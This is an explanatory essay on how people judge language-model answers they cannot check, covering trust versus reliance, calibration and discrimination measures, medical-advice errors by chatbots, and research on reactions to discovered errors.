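# How people judge language model answers they cannot verify, and whether factuality scores should count what readers already know

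## What trust and error mean when the reader cannot check the answer

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions about medicine, law and other subjects in which they have no training. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the radio station KIOS in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Some of the answers are wrong, and people who don't know the subject are poorly placed to notice. Some researchers study how people judge and use these answers. Others build tests, called factuality benchmarks, that score how often a model's statements are true.

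Punto Informatico's *Medici favorevoli all'AI, ma scettici sui chatbot per i pazienti*, an Italian news article, describes one such answer. Sina Bari, a surgeon who also leads AI work at the company iMerit, recommended a drug to a patient. The patient took out a printed ChatGPT conversation that put the drug's chance of causing a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at 45%. Bari found that the figure came from a real study but applied only to a particular subgroup of people with tuberculosis, which the patient did not have. The figure had convinced the patient that the drug would kill him, and if he had searched for the figure, he might well have found it in print.

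### Trust and reliance

The patient trusted the figure, and he relied on it when he challenged his doctor. Trust is how likely a person thinks an answer, or a system's answers in general, to be correct. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, which may be to adopt it, act on it or reject it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of AI advice, makes much the same distinction. It treats trust as a user's subjective perception and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record.

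Trust and reliance can occur without each other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes "reliance without trust", in which people depend on a system they trust little or not at all. For example, Americans who face a wait of three to six months for a primary care doctor, a figure given by Punto Informatico, may well follow a chatbot they only half believe. A person can also think an answer is very probably right but not act on it because an error would be dangerous. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a conceptual paper on explainable AI, lists workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task as other influences on reliance. A researcher therefore cannot tell from questionnaires alone whether people will follow a system, or from their choices alone whether they believe it.

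In everyday speech, people do not separate trust from reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One respondent reported trusting its information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The respondent wanted more certainty before acting in the second case, which is a matter of reliance, but the chance that ChatGPT is right is the same in both.

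### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and a reader accepts or rejects it.

| | Reader accepts the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Justified acceptance | False alarm (underreliance) |
| Answer is wrong | Accepted error (overreliance) | Discovered error |

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. The patient did both in one appointment, since he believed a wrong figure from ChatGPT and therefore rejected what was presumably sound advice from his surgeon. The table simplifies, because a reader can notice an error and follow the answer anyway, but for most questions of fact, accepting an answer is the same as believing it.

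Two quantities describe how well a reader sorts answers into these cells. Detection probability is the chance that a given kind of reader notices a given error without outside help. A false alarm is a correct statement that a reader rejects as wrong. Neither is much use alone, because someone who rejects everything detects every error but learns nothing. Someone who accepts everything from a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, but will believe all of the model's errors. Raees and Papangelis call this mere compliance. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers have formal measures of this ability and of how well trust matches accuracy.

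### Hallucinations and the tests that count them

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) stresses that this requires no intent to deceive. A language model generates text by predicting the next most likely word from statistical patterns in its training data, so the same process produces true and false sentences, and they can look alike. In Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, an article on medical chatbots, Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai Medical Center says that a doctor who is unsure will pause, hedge or order another test, whereas a model delivers the wrong answer with the same confidence as the right one. This slightly overstates the contrast, since models do sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but readers who become suspicious only when a model shows doubt will often miss its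 errors.

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts that researchers use to score how often a model's statements are true. Scoring normally requires a known correct answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about concepts that do not exist, argues that such answers are often unavailable at scale for rare and specialised subjects. Models also fabricate most on these subjects, because the training data rarely mention them. These subjects are common in medicine and law, and people ask a model about them because they lack the expertise themselves. Models therefore make the most errors where readers are least able to notice them and researchers find them hardest to measure.

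### Why readers do not check

Telling people to verify what matters is of limited help, because verification takes some of the knowledge they are missing. KIOS describes a study in which participants consulted chatbots about medical scenarios they had been given. They identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency room. Two users described the same scenario in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that user to the emergency room. The other left the phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home, although the condition was life-threatening. The second user could have recognized the error only by knowing which symptom mattered, and someone who knew that would hardly have needed the advice. OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT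 and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. That is a fair objection to the percentages, but users of a newer version would still find it hard to notice what they had left out.

Nor does polish help. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised errors less well as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

Sometimes readers learn that an answer was wrong only after they have acted on it. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He had some knowledge of the subject,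 having studied nutrition at college.

In other cases, readers may never learn that an answer was wrong. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts said this was the opposite of the right advice. InsideHook's *Google's AI Dispenses Inaccurate Medical Information* includes an explanation from Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK that a patient who followed the advice might take in too few calories and become unable to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Such a patient would struggle to tell the effects of the diet from those of the disease. False reassurance is even harder to detect, because people who believe it may stop looking for a problem. According to Report's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* (2026),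 a news agency's account of the investigation, other summaries gave false information on liver tests that could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries were accurate. The Guardian (2026) reported on 11 January that Google had nevertheless removed some of the summaries. The investigation had begun after health groups, charities and professionals raised concerns. People who already knew the right answers caught these errors, so the cases are a poor guide to how many errors ordinary readers catch. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that institutions are no better informed, because when AI guidance causes harm, there is no record of it outside the platform and users have no way to report it.

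Even readers who could check an answer may reasonably choose not to. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved, and that people might stop checking altogether once a system is right often enough. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verify, 51% said they verify selectively and 11% said they never verify. The true share who always verify is probably lower than 38%, since some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying it.

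### Discovered and accepted errors

Simple arithmetic shows what unchecked errors do to a reader's picture of a system. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and let *d* be the reader's detection probability, averaged over those errors. The reader notices a fraction *d* of the wrong answers and misses the rest. So, as shares of all answers:

- discovered errors = *e* × *d*
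- accepted errors = *e* × (1 − *d*)

The rates of discovered and undiscovered errors add up to the model's error rate, *e*. If the reader never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, they see only the discovered errors and perceive an accuracy of 1 − *e* × *d*, where *d* is the share of errors they discover. For example, two readers might each read a hundred answers from a model that gets 20% of answers wrong.

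| Reader detects | Discovered errors | Accepted errors | Perceived accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of errors | 5 | 15 | 95% | 15.8% |
| three quarters of errors | 15 | 5 | 85% | 5.9% |

The true accuracy is 80% in both rows. If knowledge of a subject helps people detect errors in it, the reader who knows less will think the system is more reliable. That reader also ends up with more false beliefs, because 15 of the 95 answers they accepted are wrong, compared with 5 of the 85 the other reader accepted.

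The distortion also affects decisions about checking. Suppose a check takes six minutes and always finds the error, and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Suppose also that both readers take the error rate they have seen as the chance that the next answer is wrong. The novice has seen a rate of 5%, expects to lose three minutes by not checking, and skips the check. But 15.8% of the answers in which the novice finds no fault are wrong, so the expected loss is nine and a half minutes and checking would save time on average. The better-informed reader has seen a rate of 15%, expects to lose nine minutes, and checks, although the real expected loss on an answer that has passed their inspection is about three and a half minutes, less than the check takes.

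False alarms, in which a reader rejects a right answer, lower perceived accuracy but in most cases don't reverse the comparison. If a reader rejects a share *f* of right answers, perceived accuracy falls to 1 − *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*. With *f* at 10% for both readers, perceived accuracy is 87% for the novice and 77% for the other reader, and the gap is unchanged. To close it, the novice's false-alarm rate would have to exceed the other reader's by 12.5 percentage points. That could happen with a novice who distrusts everything unfamiliar, so anyone who measures detection has to measure false alarms as well.

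A larger worry is that *e* and *d* may be correlated. If models fabricate most on rare subjects, and readers know least about them, the error rate will tend to be high where the detection probability is low. Suppose 5% of answers on a familiar subject are wrong and the reader notices half of those errors, while 20% of answers on an obscure subject are wrong and the reader notices one error in twenty. The reader will perceive 97.5% accuracy on the familiar subject and 99% on the obscure one, and will wrongly conclude that the model is more accurate on the obscure subject.

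Real people judge a chatbot by its reputation and tone as well as by the errors they catch, and some allow for errors they may have missed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of users said they had met a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", and so made the correction that the two imaginary readers fail to make. The 18% may include people who missed errors, as well as people who rarely use a model or only have it shorten their own text. The survey cannot separate these groups because it has no record of the answers the respondents saw.

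### Two practical questions

A person's own experience with a system is a biased guide to how far they should rely on its answers, because it leaves out the errors they accepted as true. The people who most need to know about these errors miss most of them. A sensible reader would want an error rate from someone who could check the answers, a rough idea of how likely they themselves are to notice an error on the subject, and a sense of how serious a mistake would be. How people actually adjust after they catch an error is a question for experiments.

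The other question is what a factuality score should count. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong. Half of the errors are obvious, and readers catch nine in ten of them. The other half are convincing, and readers catch one in ten. In every hundred answers, readers then discover 10 errors and accept another 10. If the developer removes all the obvious errors and none of the convincing ones, the measured error rate halves to 10% and perceived accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, but accepted errors fall only from 10 to 9. Something similar may already be happening in health advice. Illingworth put the salt question and five common health questions to four current chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake, but their answers left things out in ways a reader would not notice. This was one person's informal test, though it fits what we would expect if developers first fix the errors users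 complain about. A score that counts every error equally would show that the developer in the example had halved the problem. Detectability weighting, which counts an error for more when readers are less likely to notice it, would show a much smaller improvement, but anyone who computes such a score must first decide which readers to consider.

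## Measuring whether trust matches accuracy

Readers' own experience of a system leaves out the errors they missed. A researcher who wants to know whether their trust matches its accuracy therefore has to find out which answers are wrong before any reader sees them. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Collect answers from a model and mark each one right or wrong, using an answer key or an expert.
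2. Show the answers to readers without the marks, and ask them not to look anything up.
3. For each answer, ask how likely it is to be right, and then whether the reader accepts or rejects it.
4. Compare the probabilities and the decisions with the marks.

The probability measures trust, and the decision measures reliance. Trust can be wrong in two ways. A reader may expect too many or too few errors overall, which is poor calibration. Or the reader may expect the right number of errors but suspect the wrong answers, which is poor discrimination.

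### Calibration

The simplest measure is average over-trust, which is the reader's mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A reader who averages 85% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time over-trusts them by 15 percentage points.

Opposite mistakes cancel in this average. Suppose a reader says 50% for answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% for an equal number of answers that are right 60% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so average over-trust is zero, although every judgment was 30 points out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

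ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. The reader in the example has an ECE of 0.30, and a perfectly calibrated reader has an ECE of 0. Because ECE drops the sign, it doesn't show whether people trusted too much or too little, so both measures are worth reporting. ECE also needs a lot of data. Forty ratings spread over ten bins leave four per bin, and an accuracy computed from four answers is mostly noise.

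### Discrimination

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the difference plainly: knowing how often errors occur is not the same as knowing which answers are the errors. The usual measure of the latter is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the reader gave the right one more confidence:

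AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

An AUC of 1 means that the reader was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the reader was more confident in the right one. AUC depends only on ranking, so a reader who is 99% sure of every right answer and 98% sure of every wrong one has a perfect AUC despite being far too confident in the wrong answers.

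Two rates describe the decisions: the overreliance rate, or share of wrong answers accepted, and the underreliance rate, or share of right answers rejected.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to compare formulas than names. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of the confidence that models state in their own answers, uses "calibration gap" for mean confidence minus accuracy, while other researchers use it for the difference between readers' confidence and the model's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes a "discriminatory sense" of calibration from the sense that ECE measures.

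### Three readers of the same answers

Suppose three people read the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Reader 1 accepts 65 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Reader 2 accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both give each answer they accept a 90% chance of being right and each answer they reject a 20% chance. Reader 3 gives every answer a 70% chance and accepts them all because that is above 50%.

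| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over-trust (points) | +12.3 | −1 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.179 | 0.070 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 33% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Mistaken decisions | 29 | 20 | 30 |

Reader 3 has perfect calibration but makes the most mistakes. Only the AUC and the overreliance rate reveal the problem, which is that this reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Reader 1 tries to judge each answer but makes only one fewer mistake than they would by accepting everything. Average over-trust reveals Reader 1's overconfidence but misses two smaller problems with Reader 2, both of which ECE detects. Reader 2 is slightly too sure of the answers they accept, 86% of which are right, and too doubtful of the ones they reject, a third of which are right.

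The Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* uses, gives a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. People score best, on average, by stating their true confidence. The three readers score 0.235, 0.159 and 0.210. Reader 3 scores better than Reader 1, even though Reader 1 discriminates slightly better, because a 70% that matches the reader's accuracy is penalized less than a 90% that is too high. The Brier score alone does not show which failing a reader has.

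Counting mistakes also treats both kinds as equally bad. Reader 1 would be better off than Reader 2 if rejecting a right answer did more than 2.8 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. This could well be true of advice to go to an emergency room.

Some real people are close to Reader 1. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people reason when they can consult a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted 93% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.57. These rates cover only people who chose to open the chat, and people who expect to distrust a chatbot may not open it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that accuracy was about 46% without help, 71% when the chatbot was right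 and 31% when it was wrong. On those figures, access would raise average accuracy if the chatbot were right more than about three times in eight. Poor discrimination therefore does little harm when the model is reliable, but the harm becomes large as reliability falls.

### How readers' confidence compares with the model's

If readers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the reason may be that nobody could, or that the model has useful information that its wording doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. UC Irvine's announcement (2025) describes two gaps between people and models, one in calibration and one in discrimination.

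For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D as the next piece of text, scaled them to add up to one, and treated the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Readers saw the question, the model's answer and an explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

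The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of high-school to professional-level exam questions. The researchers chose 350 for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with 35 from each of ten topics. The short-answer questions were 336 items from Trivia QA, answered by GPT-4o mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, and most had no special knowledge of the topics. Each judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed certainty.

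| | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default wording | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default wording, readers' AUC was about 0.6 in all three cases, only a little better than guessing, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. This discrimination gap is the paper's most robust result. The calibration gap varied more. It was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, where people clearly overestimated the models' accuracy, but only 0.024 for the trivia questions.

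The choice of questions may explain some of the over-trust. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, which brought in more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they first tried but 63% of those that readers saw, and GPT-3.5 fell from 63% to 55%. A reader who knew how accurate these models usually are would have looked overconfident. But PaLM 2's accuracy only fell from 51% to 50%, and its readers had the largest calibration error of all. The objection also doesn't apply to discrimination, since knowing a model's usual accuracy doesn't help anyone pick out its wrong answers.

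The researchers computed readers' ECE for whole groups because single participants gave too few ratings. One person's overconfidence can therefore offset another's underconfidence within a bin. Their printed AUC formula omits the half credit for ties, so anyone who applies it literally would give Reader 3 a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long versions ran to a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones to 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Readers trusted short explanations more than the bare statement, and long explanations most. The comparison between long and short explanations gave a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data fit a real difference 25 times better than no difference. Yet the extra text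 did not help readers find errors. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data fit no difference about four times better than a real one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame, since developers tune models on the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

Readers' confidence also depended strongly on how certain an answer sounded. It was lowest for answers that opened with "I am not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". The researchers then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the best rule used "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above that. As the table shows, matching the wording reduced readers' calibration error and raised their AUC for every model, though their AUC stayed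 below the model's own.

This was a simulation in which the researchers reused existing data and kept only the judgments where the wording happened to fit the rule. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on those same data, which inflates the apparent benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still above the 0.589 for default wording. People who regularly see matched wording might also come to treat it differently from people who see a random mixture.

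Matching the wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Overall, they scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% alone, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Better discrimination helped them recognize when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer themselves. This discrimination would help more where readers can look up the answer or ask someone.

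### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o mini from 2024. Several 2026 papers test parts of the finding on later models, but none of those described below repeats the whole experiment.

Wording that matches a model's confidence can only be as reliable as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews published results and finds that models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, so the models in the Irvine study were typical. The paper calculates that, with separation this imperfect, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

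The confidence models state in words or numbers can be much worse calibrated. *BAS* (2026), which compares self-reported confidence across tasks, finds an ECE near zero for large models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without options, ECE ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%. The SimpleQA result is more relevant to chatbots because people usually ask them questions without options. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), recent models from six companies rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, and the models as a group were right far less often than such ratings imply. The number of wrong answers given with high confidence depended heavily on the scoring method, but it was substantial under every method the researchers tried. *ConfidenceBench*,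 which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones.

Steyvers and colleagues took confidence from the models' internal probabilities, so these results do not refute their remedy. But the results mean that a developer cannot get the same benefit just by asking a current model how sure it is and putting the reply into words.

### Ways of asking

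The way a researcher asks about trust affects the result. Stated probabilities are easy to collect, and ECE and AUC both need them, but people lose nothing by giving a careless number. Betting money gives people a reason to answer carefully, but it mixes trust with dislike of risk, since a cautious person will bet little even on an answer they believe.

In an advice-taking experiment, participants answer a question, see the model's answer and may then revise their own. The size of the revision measures how much they relied on the advice, which is easy to misread as how much they trusted it. For example, someone who knows nothing about the subject has a 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, so they are better off adopting the model's answer even if they think it is only 40% likely to be right.

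Whether people may decline to answer also affects what a study can detect. Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants say "I don't know". According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 44% of participants did so without AI and 3% with it. A forced choice between accepting and rejecting would have hidden this drop. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with AI, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%, so average over-trust went from 3 points to 67. Paying participants for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%. The researchers had chosen questions that the model usually got wrong, so that nobody could defend deferring to it as sensible delegation. Because of that choice, the 67-point figure is a poor guide to over-trust in ordinary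 use, where most answers are right.

Researchers can measure how much people doubt a text by what they will pay to have it fact-checked. Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, registered an experiment of this kind and ran it between June and August 2023, with a planned sample of 450. Participants read a paragraph by a person or by ChatGPT, then chose to trust it, not to trust it or to buy a fact-check. They earned a bonus if they correctly judged whether the paragraph contained errors, or a smaller, guaranteed bonus if they bought the fact-check.

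Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct judgment pays $1, a wrong one pays nothing, and a reader who buys the fact-check is sure to end up with 80 cents. A reader who thinks the paragraph is 90% likely to be free of errors expects 90 cents from trusting it and should not buy the fact-check, while one who thinks it is 60% likely expects only 60 cents and should. Buying is the best choice whenever the reader's confidence is between 20% and 80%. The experiment therefore places each reader in a range of confidence, which is too coarse for calculating an ECE, but readers make their choices with real money at stake.

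Participants who had to guess who wrote a paragraph trusted it more when they thought the author was human than when they thought it was ChatGPT. This may be because doubtful details led them to guess ChatGPT, rather than because they were prejudiced against it. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants who the author was. In *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024), Buchanan reports that readers who saw a label bought more fact-checks, whether the label named a human or ChatGPT, and trusted their own judgment less. She considers the extra checking mostly a good thing. It helps readers tell accurate paragraphs from inaccurate ones only if the extra checks fall more often on paragraphs that contain errors. She also describes the paper as a product of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

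### Judging one's own work after AI help

People often turn a model's answer into their own work and then have to judge the result. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, had 246 people use ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. Their mean confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, and individual AUCs clustered around 0.6, much as in the Irvine experiments.

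The participants also thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They overestimated the model by about as much as they overestimated themselves, so much of their overconfidence in their own scores probably came from trusting ChatGPT. It fits this reading that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the work by the research institute HIIT.

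Not all of the overestimate comes from AI. Participants guessed that they would have solved 11.61 problems unaided, while an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had solved 9.45. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that people would overrate themselves by about two points even without AI. A second study, of 452 people, included a control group without AI and promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that the AI group again scored higher and again overestimated its score, despite the bonus. Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but with AI, strong and weak participants overestimated by similar amounts.

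HIIT goes too far when it describes the greater overconfidence of people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the first study, the correlation between technical understanding of AI and error in self-assessment was only 0.21. The Dunning–Kruger effect also concerns skill at the task, not knowledge of AI.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such inflation among 704 people who predicted their scores on a six-item final test. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Predicting a score on a short test is a different task from judging 20 answers produced with ChatGPT, so the two results need not conflict. Mean AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI alone, and this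 difference was not significant either. However, AUC cannot be computed for someone who gets every item right or every item wrong. Because the test was so short, this excluded 303 of the 704 participants from the comparison. A researcher who wants an AUC for each person needs enough questions that nearly everyone gets some right and some wrong.

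## Measuring what people do after they discover an error

An error that people notice in one of a model's answers may change how they treat the next. Respondents to the survey by Ryser and colleagues reacted to errors in different ways, although a common claim is that people stop relying on a chatbot after they catch it in an error. One respondent became "a bit suspicious" of ChatGPT but used it no less. Another used it less as a source of information and went back to Google. A third, who had just seen the survey's example of a hallucination, wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether.

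The claim merges three outcomes: lower trust, less reliance on the next answer, and leaving the product. Researchers can measure trust by asking people, before and after they discover the error, how likely an answer is to be correct. They can measure reliance by observing whether people adopt the next answer less readily or check it more. To measure leaving, they have to track for weeks whether people open the product again. A study that measures one of these outcomes doesn't show whether the other two occurred.

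### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid using an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. The idea is older than chatbots, and the usual reference for it is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper as finding that people tend to avoid algorithmic decision support after seeing it make errors.

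Researchers worried about this because the algorithms were often better than the people who rejected them. Ahn and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies that compared algorithms with clinicians at predicting health outcomes. The algorithms did better in 64, the two did about equally well in another 64, and the clinicians did better in eight. A clinician who drops such a tool after one bad prediction will probably make more mistakes afterwards. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject if they would otherwise have to guess, but it is weaker if they could ask an expert.

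Seeing an algorithm's results doesn't always make people rely on it less. Ahn and colleagues had 1,511 people estimate how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They then saw an AI prediction and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice", or how far a person moves towards the advice. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it fully, and negative for someone who moves away from it.

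Participants relied more on the AI when they were told the true outcome after each couple, and this feedback increased reliance more consistently than explaining how the AI worked. The researchers had chosen a task at which AI outperforms people, so the feedback mostly showed participants that the advice was useful. Reliance rose overall, but in an exploratory analysis, participants who had adopted a prediction that turned out worse than their own first estimate relied on the AI less in later tasks and often moved away from its advice.

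### How far an error should lower trust

Calling a reaction excessive requires some idea of a reasonable one. Bayesian statistics offers a simple yardstick, in which a person's belief about a model's accuracy works like a tally of right and wrong answers. A Beta(*a*, *b*) belief corresponds to a tally of *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and the expected accuracy is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After the person sees *r* more right answers and *w* more wrong ones, it becomes:

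expected accuracy = (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *r* + *w*)

Someone with a Beta(9, 1) belief expects 90% accuracy. One error lowers this to 9/11, or 82%, and five errors in a row lower it to 9/15, or 60%. How far it should fall depends on how much experience lies behind the 90%:

| Experience behind a 90% expectation | After one error | After five errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Worth one answer: Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 45% | 15% |
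| Worth ten answers: Beta(9, 1) | 82% | 60% |
| Worth a hundred answers: Beta(90, 10) | 89% | 86% |

A newcomer who stops trusting a model after one error and a regular user who still trusts it after five may both be reasoning well. A researcher has to find out how reliable each of them had expected the model to be, and how firmly they believed it, before calling either of them irrational.

The tally shows what a person should believe, but what they should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a right answer saves an hour and acting on a wrong one wastes five. Acting then saves time on average only if the answer is more than 83% likely to be right. With a Beta(9, 1) belief, one error lowers the expected chance of a right answer from 90% to 82%, so the person should stop acting on unchecked answers even though their trust has fallen only slightly. If a wrong answer wastes only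 one hour, the threshold is 50%, and the same person should carry on until they have seen nine errors in a row.

Withdrawal is excessive when the person still expects the model to be accurate enough for the task and has no better alternative. Leaving the product altogether is harder to justify, because most products have some uses in which errors do little harm. Switching may be reasonable if a rival is equally convenient and more accurate, though the rival may only seem more accurate because the person hasn't caught its errors yet.

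The yardstick assumes that people discover every error, but a reader who discovers only a fraction *d* of errors perceives an accuracy of 1 − *e* × *d*, where *e* is the error rate. It also treats all answers as equally informative about the next one, although an error about an obscure poet is weak evidence of how well a model does arithmetic.

### A betting experiment with a simulated system

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tracked how people reacted to errors over 60 questions. Each question came with an answer and a confidence score. Participants decided whether the answer was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their decision. They then learned the truth and won or lost the money.

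The study used no real question-answering system. A program decided which answers counted as right and generated the scores. The researchers invented the questions and left out key information, so participants could not answer them from what they knew or with a search engine. They had first tried real questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money.

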